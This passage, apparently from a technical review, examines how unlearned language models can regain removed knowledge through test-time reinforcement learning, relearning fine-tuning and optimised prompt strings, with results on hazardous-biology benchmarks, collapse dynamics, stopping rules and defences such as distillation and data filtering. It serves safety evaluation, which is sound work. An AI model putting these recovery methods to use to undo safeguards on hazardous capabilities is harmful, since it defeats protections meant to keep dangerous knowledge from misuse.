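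Even a score of zero can come from unfamiliarity with the test. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 before training and 36.4% after plain TTRL. The vote had no access to the right answers, so the model must have been able to produce many of them almost from the start. The test cut answers off at 2,560 tokens, so the model may have scored zero at first because it ran out of space. If someone had first put this model through unlearning and measured only these two scores, the increase would have looked like a dramatic recovery.

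Unlearning can create this kind of unfamiliarity. A model that has been trained to refuse, or that picks the same letter for every multiple-choice question, may score badly on questions it still has the knowledge to answer. Training that restores normal answering then raises the score without adding any knowledge of the target. This would still be bad news for a developer, because it would mean that the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. But the model may also have improved at the test in ways unrelated to unlearning, as Llama-3.2-3B did.

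To separate these explanations, one could give the original model the same training and compare the gap between the two models before and after. If both improve equally, the unlearned model has recovered nothing that unlearning specifically removed. One could also train the unlearned model on questions in the same format about other algorithms, then test it on the forgotten one. A large gain would suggest that its problem was the format or a general habit of refusing.

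The same concern applies to the Strassen experiment, even though it used a real checker. The unlearned model was worse at programming in general, so some of what test-time RL restored may have been ordinary programming skill. To measure how much, one could train the unlearned model on a different matrix problem, with no mention of Strassen's algorithm, and then repeat the 128 trials with the hint.

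## Reward curves, collapse and the choice of when to stop

Majority-vote training can improve a model for a while and then ruin it if the run continues. Training with a checker avoids this problem, but if the run stops as soon as one program passes, the model can appear to have recovered even if it has learned nothing. In both cases, whether the model appears to have recovered depends on what the reward measures and on the rule for ending the run.

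### Why a model's own votes help and then hurt

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that come from a model's own answers or confidence. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. At first the model improved at least as much as one trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, which they call collapse.

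Their explanation starts with a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training could fully maximise the voting reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). A real training step raises the odds by less, but if the same answer stays in the majority, its probability still approaches 1. On four problems that He and colleagues tracked, the majority answer had a probability of 11% to 22% at step 5 and more than 98% at step 50.

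The same formula applies whether the majority answer is right or wrong. When the majority is right, a model that was often right becomes almost always right, which explains the early gains, but when it is wrong, the remaining correct answers disappear. Liao and colleagues found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the balance of gains and losses is worst on the problems people most want to solve.

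He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own text. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer that was already most likely.

Tuning the training settings delayed collapse but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around step 1,000. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More rollouts make a vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the majority's advantage.

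Other confidence rewards failed in more visible ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token lowers this product, so the model's answers became too short. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. A plot of answer length can reveal these problems even when the reward curve looks normal.

### The Model Collapse Step

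He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer.

This measure can be high even when the model is always wrong, because of the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described. It is 94% if 16 rollouts give 16 different wrong answers, but 0% if all 16 give the same wrong answer. An average below 1% therefore means that the model gives nearly unanimous wrong answers to almost every question, and by then it is far too late to stop training.

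The measure is meant instead to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. He et al. ran seven models with settings chosen to make them collapse quickly. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models in the ordinary way. Seven models is a small sample, but the test could still help in choosing among candidates.

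He and colleagues say the indicator needs no true answers. This seems mistaken, because their own formula for reward accuracy compares every reward with the one the true answer would give. Someone trying to recover a fact they don't know could not calculate it.

### Are small training sets safe?

The size of the training set mattered more than most settings. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They also trained on the 40 problems of a single competition, as one would at test time, and performance rose and then levelled off.

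However, a small training set is "safe" only in that it protects the model's general ability. The model can still learn wrong answers to the questions in the set. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After about 100 steps, none of the voted labels was right, yet the model still improved on two competitions it had not trained on. This is a problem for someone trying to recover an unlearned capability, because the questions in the set are the ones they need the model to answer correctly.

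This also resolves an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who saw accuracy fall to zero on AIME 2025. They measured accuracy on the questions used for training, whereas He and colleagues judged safety largely by performance on other questions. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and a model can learn to give the same wrong answer to each of them every time while still being able to do mathematics.

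The formula for a single question can't explain why larger question sets are more dangerous. If the model only converged on its original majority answer to each question, accuracy would level off instead of collapsing. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the collapse to parameters that affect many answers at once, such as those behind a preference for a certain number or format.

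In Ding's model, training on a question makes the model more confident in its answer to that question and also shifts the shared parameters. With N questions, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so confidence in each answer builds N times more slowly. Every question updates the shared parameters, so the rate at which they change does not depend on N. A small shared bias grows while the model is undecided on most questions and shrinks once the model is confident. With more questions, the model stays undecided for longer, and the bias may have time to grow until the model gives every question the same answer.

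This gives a critical number of questions, above which the model collapses:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\!\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here δ is the initial size of the shared bias, and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer. F(a) is how fast the model becomes more certain of its answer to a question when its initial confidence is a, and F* is the value of F when shared biases stop growing. For questions with two possible answers and votes among three rollouts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the preferred answer, and F* is about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6.

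With λ set arbitrarily to 0.2, the critical number is about 120 if the model starts with a 62% preference for one answer on each question, and about 480 if it starts with a 70% preference. Above 79%, the simulated model never collapses. Halving λ quadruples each critical number. The limit of 128 problems is therefore better understood as a result for one model and one dataset than as a general rule.

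Ding also tested the explanation in a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for the Transformer were correct no more often than always predicting collapse would have been.

An unlearned model might collapse with far fewer questions. Ding's calculation assumes that different questions start with different preferred answers, so their effects on the shared parameters initially cancel. If the model prefers to refuse every question about an algorithm, those effects add up from the first step.

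### Changing labels as a warning

The label that wins the vote often changes early in training. Lin and colleagues measured this with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer differs from that of the previous step. In most of their runs, it rose while several answers were competing and fell once one answer dominated. Accuracy began to drop visibly only after that. Unlike the Model Collapse Step, the flip rate can provide a warning when the true answers are unavailable.

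A falling flip rate is an ambiguous warning, though, because the rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer. Lin and colleagues therefore use it to adjust training on individual problems rather than to stop the whole run. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives smaller rewards while a problem's label is unstable, gives a small reward to common runner-up answers, and skips most updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with other answers.

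This reduced the share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly got worse, from 53.8% to 24.0%. The model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with plain TTRL to 29.2%. Scaling the rewards by flip rate produced more than half of this gain on its own, which suggests that flip rate is a useful signal.

Lin and colleagues also claim to have causal evidence that controlling the flips improves accuracy. Part of that evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53.8% on AMC with their method and 52.4% without it, a difference of about one problem out of 83.

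They found the flip rate most useful when a model starts with an accuracy of 30% to 70%, and unreliable when it starts near zero, as an unlearned model probably would. If a refusal wins every vote from the beginning, the flip rate stays at zero and gives no warning that training is making the refusal more common. Reading a few of the winning answers would reveal this.

### How to read the curve

The same shape can mean different things depending on where the reward comes from:

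| Curve | Reward from a checker | Reward from a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at zero | No rollout has passed, so success is rare or impossible | Cannot happen if every rollout has a vote, because some answer always wins |
| Sudden rise | Passing rollouts have become common, if the rise lasts | The rollouts have begun to agree, perhaps on a wrong answer |
| Slow rise | More rollouts pass, or passing programs run faster | Agreement is growing |
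| Rise, then fall | The model got worse, or some runs left the average | Agreement grew and then broke down |
| Reward rises while true accuracy falls | Ruled out for a pass-or-fail reward with thorough tests | The usual form of collapse |

A sudden rise does not have to come from a sudden discovery. The formula for the majority answer also applies to a pass-or-fail checker, with correct answers in place of the majority. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 0.1% and each step doubles the odds. Its success rate is only about 3% after five steps, but it is 51% after ten and 97% after 15. With 16 rollouts per step, the curve would probably stay at zero for the first few steps and then shoot up, although the odds grew at a constant rate. (Under plain GRPO, this growth can begin only after a first success.)

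When a checker supplies the reward, a rising reward rules out falling accuracy only if the reward measures nothing else. The 1/T reward that Zhao and colleagues used also depends on running time. If ten of 16 programs pass and each takes two seconds, the average reward is 0.31. If only eight pass but each takes one second, the average is 0.50, so the reward has risen by 60% while the pass rate has fallen from 62.5% to 50%. Plotting the pass rate separately would show the drop. Gaps in the tests can also make the reward rise without real progress, and even a perfect checker doesn't measure the model's performance on other tasks.

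Some studies plot the best score found so far instead of the average reward. This curve can't fall, so it can't show a collapse. It can also stay flat for a long time before another gain. In one run in *Evolving in Thought Space*, the best score stopped improving at update 7 and rose again only after update 25. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that further training would be useless.

### What a first success proves

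Suppose a frozen model has a 0.2% chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 0.002). It fails all of 128 trials with probability

$$0.998^{128} \approx 0.77$$

Now someone runs test-time RL for 30 steps of 16 rollouts, and suppose the training has no effect at all. The chance of at least one success in these 480 further attempts is

$$1 - 0.998^{480} \approx 0.62$$

In 48% of such experiments, the model would fail completely before training and succeed during it, even though it had not changed.

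Stopping at the first success means never seeing the later batches that could help distinguish luck from learning. If the success was luck, 97% of those batches would contain no success, whereas successes should become more common if the model had learned something. Stopping there also makes the curve end with a jump whether or not the model has improved, because the last batch always contains at least one success. Its measured success rate is therefore at least 1/16, or 6.25%, which is more than 30 times the true rate in this example.

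The remedy is a frozen control with the same sampling budget, prompt and limit on answer length. The control needs the full 480 attempts even if the training run stopped early, because successful runs are short partly by luck. If both models have a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, the control succeeds 62% of the time with the full budget, but only about 32% of the time with the number of attempts that a successful training run used. With the smaller budget, training would appear to have nearly doubled the chance of success.

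A single control run can also mislead, since a model with a 0.2% success rate has a 38% chance of failing 480 times in a row. Letting both models use the whole budget and counting their successes is a better comparison. The frozen model would average about one success, so 30 from the trained model would be hard to attribute to luck.

### Comparing stopping rules

| Stopping rule | What a stopped run proves |
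|---|---|
| First success | A model produced one passing solution at some point in the run |
| Reward threshold | With a checker, the model passes often on this task; with a vote, it agrees with itself |
| Collapse detection | The run met that definition of collapse, not that the capability is absent |
| Held-out accuracy | The model reached that accuracy on problems it did not train on |
| Fixed budget | The model did or did not succeed within that number of attempts |

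Even a low reward threshold makes a lucky result much less likely. In the example above, luck would satisfy a rule that requires one pass in 62% of runs, but would satisfy a rule that requires two passes in the same batch of 16 in only 1.4%. But if the frozen model's true success rate were 1%, luck would satisfy the two-pass rule in 28% of runs. Requiring half of the batch to pass is safer, because luck would almost never produce that at either success rate.

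Collapse detection saves computing power, but it can end a promising run. He et al. trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which each model judged its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. A detector that reacted to the first drop would have ended the run too soon. A run stopped for collapse is also weak evidence that unlearning removed the capability, because a different learning rate or reward might have kept the training stable.

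Held-out accuracy is the best protection against a misleading reward, but it requires problems with known answers that the model doesn't train on. For the Strassen task, one could train on one of the eight variants and test on the others. If the training step is chosen for its high held-out score, that score partly reflects luck, so the final figure should come from a third set of problems.

A budget fixed in advance is the easiest stopping rule to interpret. A run rewarded by voting can continue past its best point under this rule, but saving the weights at regular intervals solves this. For a recovery experiment with a checker, I would use a fixed budget, run the frozen control for the same number of attempts, and test the final weights on fresh samples.

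### One good solution or a reliable model

Stopping at the first success is reasonable when the aim is to find one excellent solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced TTT-Discover (Test-Time Training to Discover) for this purpose in January 2026. It returns the best solution from any step of the run. A solution that a checker has confirmed remains valid even if the model later collapses, and the trained model can be thrown away.

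A frozen control is still needed to tell whether training helped. In Erdős' minimum overlap problem, which is about dividing whole numbers into two sets, researchers try to prove the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. The previous best bound, from AlphaEvolve, was 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, but the best of 25,600 samples from the frozen model had already reached 0.380906, which is more than a third of the improvement without any training.

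TTT-Discover also keeps earlier solutions and gives the model promising ones to build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effect of this reuse from that of training on a task where the model had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Each method had the same number of samples:

| Weight updates | Best time without reuse | Best time with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 5,352 μs | 2,061 μs |
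| Reinforcement learning on average reward | 5,329 μs | 1,986 μs |
| TTT-Discover's objective, which favours the best attempts | 5,274 μs | 1,203 μs |

Training without reusing earlier programs barely improved on the frozen model. Reuse without training cut the running time by 61%, and adding TTT-Discover's training cut it by another 42%, beating the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. These are the best times from individual runs, so small differences may be noise, but the large ones are unlikely to be. A fair control therefore needs an equal number of samples and, if the trained model can build on its earlier programs, must let the frozen model do so too.

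The result also makes the Strassen recovery somewhat more surprising, because it shows that ordinary test-time RL can make 25,600 attempts at a problem and do almost no better than sampling. Zhao and colleagues trained with a form of GRPO, which is closer to the middle row than to the bottom one, and they do not describe reusing earlier programs. Their task was different, though, since the prompt already contained the algorithm.

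A single solution does not show that the model itself has recovered a capability. The model should succeed repeatedly after training has ended, with its weights frozen and its earlier solutions removed from the prompt. If it failed all 128 trials before training, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. A model with that rate would pass eight or more of 128 fresh trials only about 1% of the time, so eight passes would be good evidence that training had raised the success rate. However, a rate of 6% would still be far from reliable.

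Someone who needs only one working program, and has a checker that can recognise it, may not care whether the model learned to write it or got lucky once in 500 attempts. A developer who wants to prevent people from getting such a program should therefore measure how often the frozen model succeeds over thousands of attempts, as well as what it can do after training.

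## How unlearning holds up under other kinds of further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it on text, either to restore what it has lost or for an unrelated purpose. Researchers have tested unlearned models against fine-tuning far more often than against test-time RL. They mostly use relearning tests, which measure how much of the lost knowledge returns after an unlearned model is fine-tuned on some text. Most of the lost knowledge returns with most unlearning methods.

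### Testing on separate facts

If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on forgotten facts and then asks about those same facts, a good score may only show that the fine-tuning taught them again. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024), avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others:

1. Collect independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
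2. Split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
3. Have the model unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Ask it about V.

For example, knowing the dates of other events doesn't help anyone decide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model answers many such questions correctly after step 4, the fine-tuning can't have taught it the answers. They must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning only made the model use them again. Unlearning had suppressed T and V in the same way, so reversing the suppression for T also reversed much of it for V.

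Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with about 630 facts in T and 157 in V. They tried gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, the activation-scrambling method RMU, and training on wrong answers. They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

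The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, was at least 88% with every method. The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so better test-taking alone should not raise the recovery rate much.

The recovery rate makes guessing look like partial recovery. Suppose the original model scores 64% on questions with four options. A model that only guesses would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%, so the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

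To check the design, Deeb and Roger invented names and gave them random birth years, so the facts were independent of each other. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above guessing.

Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% when the unlearning used gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high with RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. The result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that benchmarks built on invented facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

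The test has two other limits. A low recovery rate does not prove removal, because a model might suppress each fact in a different part of its weights, and training on T would then do little to recover V. The test also doesn't suit most capabilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where it is hard to find two sets of skills that share almost nothing. Algorithms would pose the same difficulty, because a model that relearns one fast recursive algorithm may get better at implementing Strassen's without remembering anything about it.

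### When the test teaches the answers

Even facts about different people may not be independent in practice. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model that predates the TOFU benchmark of fictional authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned regularities in how the questions were written. An unlearned model would benefit from the same regularities, and an evaluator without this control would count the improvement as recovered knowledge.

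A prompt can also supply answers. One attack on unlearned models searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes them answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions, which takes about 1,430 bits. They optimised such a string on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had overfitted to the test. The string raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had unlearned nothing, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible, and the step-by-step Strassen hint falls far short of that standard.

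But re-teaching can't explain the most dramatic recoveries. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on questions about hazardous biology, compared with 64.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%. Five samples of other material cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Hu and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a small amount of loosely related text could restore knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten.

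The best way to distinguish re-teaching from recovery is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. The scores below measure how much of the forgotten material the model reproduces before and after fine-tuning on a mixture of forgotten and other facts. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is an unlearning method that treats the forgotten text as a bad answer.

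| Version | Score before | Score after | General ability before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Pruning, strongest setting | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The training data included forgotten facts, so it could have retaught them to the RMU model. But the control model, which had never seen those facts, learned hardly any of them from the same training. The RMU model's score rose by 0.637, so nearly all of that increase must reflect information still in its weights.

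The last row is a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, which sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forgotten material than for everything else. They reason that fine-tuning mostly changes the weights its training text activates, so fine-tuning on ordinary text should leave the zeroed weights alone. This method came closest to the never-trained model, but the model lost about a third of its general ability. A milder setting preserved more of that ability but let more of the facts return.

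### Relearning at different learning rates

Many developers of unlearning methods have tried to make them resist relearning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten such defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. For each model, they counted the fine-tuning steps needed to score above 60%, with five learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and three random seeds. These are some of the average results:

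| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Starting accuracy | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached in 510 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |

None of the earlier methods withstood fine-tuning at every learning rate, and testing at only one rate can be misleading. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, would look very durable if tested only at the lowest rate, where its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At the highest rate, its accuracy passed 60% after 66 steps.

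One explanation for this fragility is that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights can reverse the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes sharpness-aware training, which is meant to fix this by unlearning against the worst small change an attacker could make. It made little difference in tests by Rosati and colleagues. At the lowest rate, NPO did not reach 60% with or without it. At the other rates, NPO took an average of 40 to 66 steps to reach 60% without sharpness-aware training and 43 to 73 with it.

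The 60% threshold is well above the untouched model's starting score of 48.2%, so the fine-tuning must have both reversed the unlearning and taught the models something new, perhaps only how to handle the test. The step counts are more informative when compared with the untouched model's. ELM started below chance and took 20 to 120 steps to reach the threshold, hardly more than the 10 to 93 steps the untouched model took.

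Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence, which rescales the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but ordinary training breaks down. At strong settings, every relearning run on the biology questions failed, within about ten steps on average. The defence obstructs training but does not remove any knowledge. They prove that someone who understands the method can restore normal training, though this makes the model larger, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They therefore recommend their defence against accidental misuse rather than determined attackers.

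### Which changes reverse quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (May 2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They recorded the model's internal activations on the forgotten text and split them into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

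Their theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps as approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is the variance of the component and c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the larger component, it has reversed only 2.3% of the change in the smaller one. Reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps.

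This suggests putting the unlearning into the minor components, which Xiao and colleagues did by subtracting the dominant ones before computing the forget loss. They tested the models with the split into T and V that Deeb and Roger introduced. On cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, the results were:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
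| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. With the best combination, the model regained only 5.7 points and kept almost all of its general knowledge. But MLP Breaking by itself did very little for RMU, so most of the durability seems to come from combining it with CIR.

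*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports another improvement. After relearning on 60 samples, a model that had unlearned biology with NPO answered 63% of the questions correctly, while a version with the new protection answered 36%. Both methods still need testing over a wide range of learning rates and much longer runs before they count as durable, because several of the defences that failed in February had also looked durable at a single setting.

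### Damaged models and genuine recovery

A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning broke it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much each had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights on three kinds of text: the target material, related material worth keeping, and general text. They then gave 11 of the models the same amount of relearning.

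| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the target, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

Relearning gains near zero came from models that had forgotten nothing and from models that could hardly function, so here they were not the sign of durable unlearning that they would normally be. After gradient ascent, the model's perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was about a thousand times higher than before. The model relearned nothing because little of it still worked. Relearning results should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy after unlearning and its general ability.

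Damage to a model's general ability doesn't always prevent relearning, and fine-tuning sometimes repairs it. In the TOFU experiments by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced the model's general ability score to 0.199. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.598 and raised the score for forgotten material from 0.086 to 0.401. Some of the second increase may have come from the recovery in general ability, because a model has to be able to form sentences to reproduce facts.

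Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate how much of a removed capability has returned. In an August 2026 probe of unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a researcher altered the models' internal activations and then read the explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, with reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or did not support it.

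Much of the incoherence came from the unlearned models themselves, since only 60–63% of the answers that were correct both before and after the change passed the same check. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that more than half of the recovery was illusory. The samples were small, but they show why an evaluator should read some answers as well as count them, because a model that picks the right letter and then explains it wrongly gives little usable information.

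### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning could be more durable if the suppressed knowledge never reached the released weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, June 2025) proposed distilling the unlearned model into a student that starts from random weights and is trained to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The student sees only those outputs, so it has little opportunity to acquire the suppressed capability if the unlearned model never displays it.

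Their preliminary experiment shows that a model's behaviour does not reveal what its weights contain. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and an "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical outputs in both languages, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. When they trained both models on Korean text, however, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

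Results were similar for a model that could do all four arithmetic operations and was meant to unlearn multiplication and division. Because arithmetic is a skill, this test is more relevant to algorithms than tests on lists of facts are.

In practice there is no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. To save computing power, they started the student from a damaged copy of the teacher rather than from random weights:

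$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard. At α = 0, the student is simply the unlearned model. As α rises, relearning becomes slower, but the student needs more training to regain its useful abilities. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power.

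That is still a large share of the cost of training a model from scratch, and few developers would spend that much on unlearning alone. The expense makes more sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since they can do the unlearning first.

The evidence is also weaker for realistic models. The language experiments used models with 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the limited distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Distillation also gave less protection when unlearning had suppressed multiplication and division less completely in the teacher. A teacher that occasionally reveals the forgotten material may pass some of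 it on to the student.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The more direct approach is to keep the material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

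The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise their scores, but it quickly disabled a safeguard that scrambles activations.

Rosati and colleagues got a less reassuring result with one of these models. It resisted fine-tuning for longer than any of the unlearned models, and was still at 47.6% after 510 steps at the second-highest learning rate. But at the highest rate, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. The two studies may not measure quite the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set of biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of the rise to 60% could therefore come from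 the model using such clues better. It could also come from ordinary learning, which no filter can prevent if the person doing the fine-tuning has the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. Adding the activation-scrambling safeguard reduced this, but none of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Similarly, a model that had never read about Strassen's algorithm might be able to follow a good description of it. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, and developers have to decide what to exclude before they know what the model will be able to do.

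### What each test needs

Relearning and reinforcement learning start from different resources, so a model may withstand one and not the other.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What a large recovery shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A way to recognise a right answer | The released weights already produce it sometimes | Misses what only returns with training |
| Relearning on the forgotten text | The text | Retained knowledge, if a never-trained model learns much more slowly | Teaches the answers |
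| Relearning on separate facts | Independent facts that the model unlearned together | The knowledge was still in the weights | Unsuitable for most capabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to score answers and an occasional success | The model can learn to produce the answer reliably | Often fails if success is too rare |

Fine-tuning can teach a model to write text it would never have produced on its own, whereas reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally or earn partial credit, and even that may not be enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that a substantial share of difficult examples were never learned during GRPO training, and that positive rewards did not guarantee learning.

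Reinforcement learning can be effective when successes occur. In a July 2026 report, reward-driven training raised a model's recall of unlearned synthetic facts from about 5% to 60%. Like the relearning results, this concerns facts. The Strassen experiment remains unusual in testing an algorithm, and its detailed hint gave the model the kind of information that a relearning test provides through training text.

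A recovery rate of 88% on separate facts is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than five successful Strassen variants out of eight, because the training could not have supplied the missing facts. The Strassen result is more relevant to whether someone could get a working program out of the model.

### What a developer should report

A developer who says that a model has unlearned something should report pass@k, or leak@k for graded answers, and not just the score of a single answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise how leakage grows with the number of samples by fitting

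$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where L₁ is the leakage from one answer and γ is how fast it grows. Two models can both leak 5% of the forgotten information in one answer. If γ is 0.02 for one and 0.1 for the other, the best of 128 answers will leak about 14% from the first and 42% from the second. A table that gives only the 5% makes them look equally safe.

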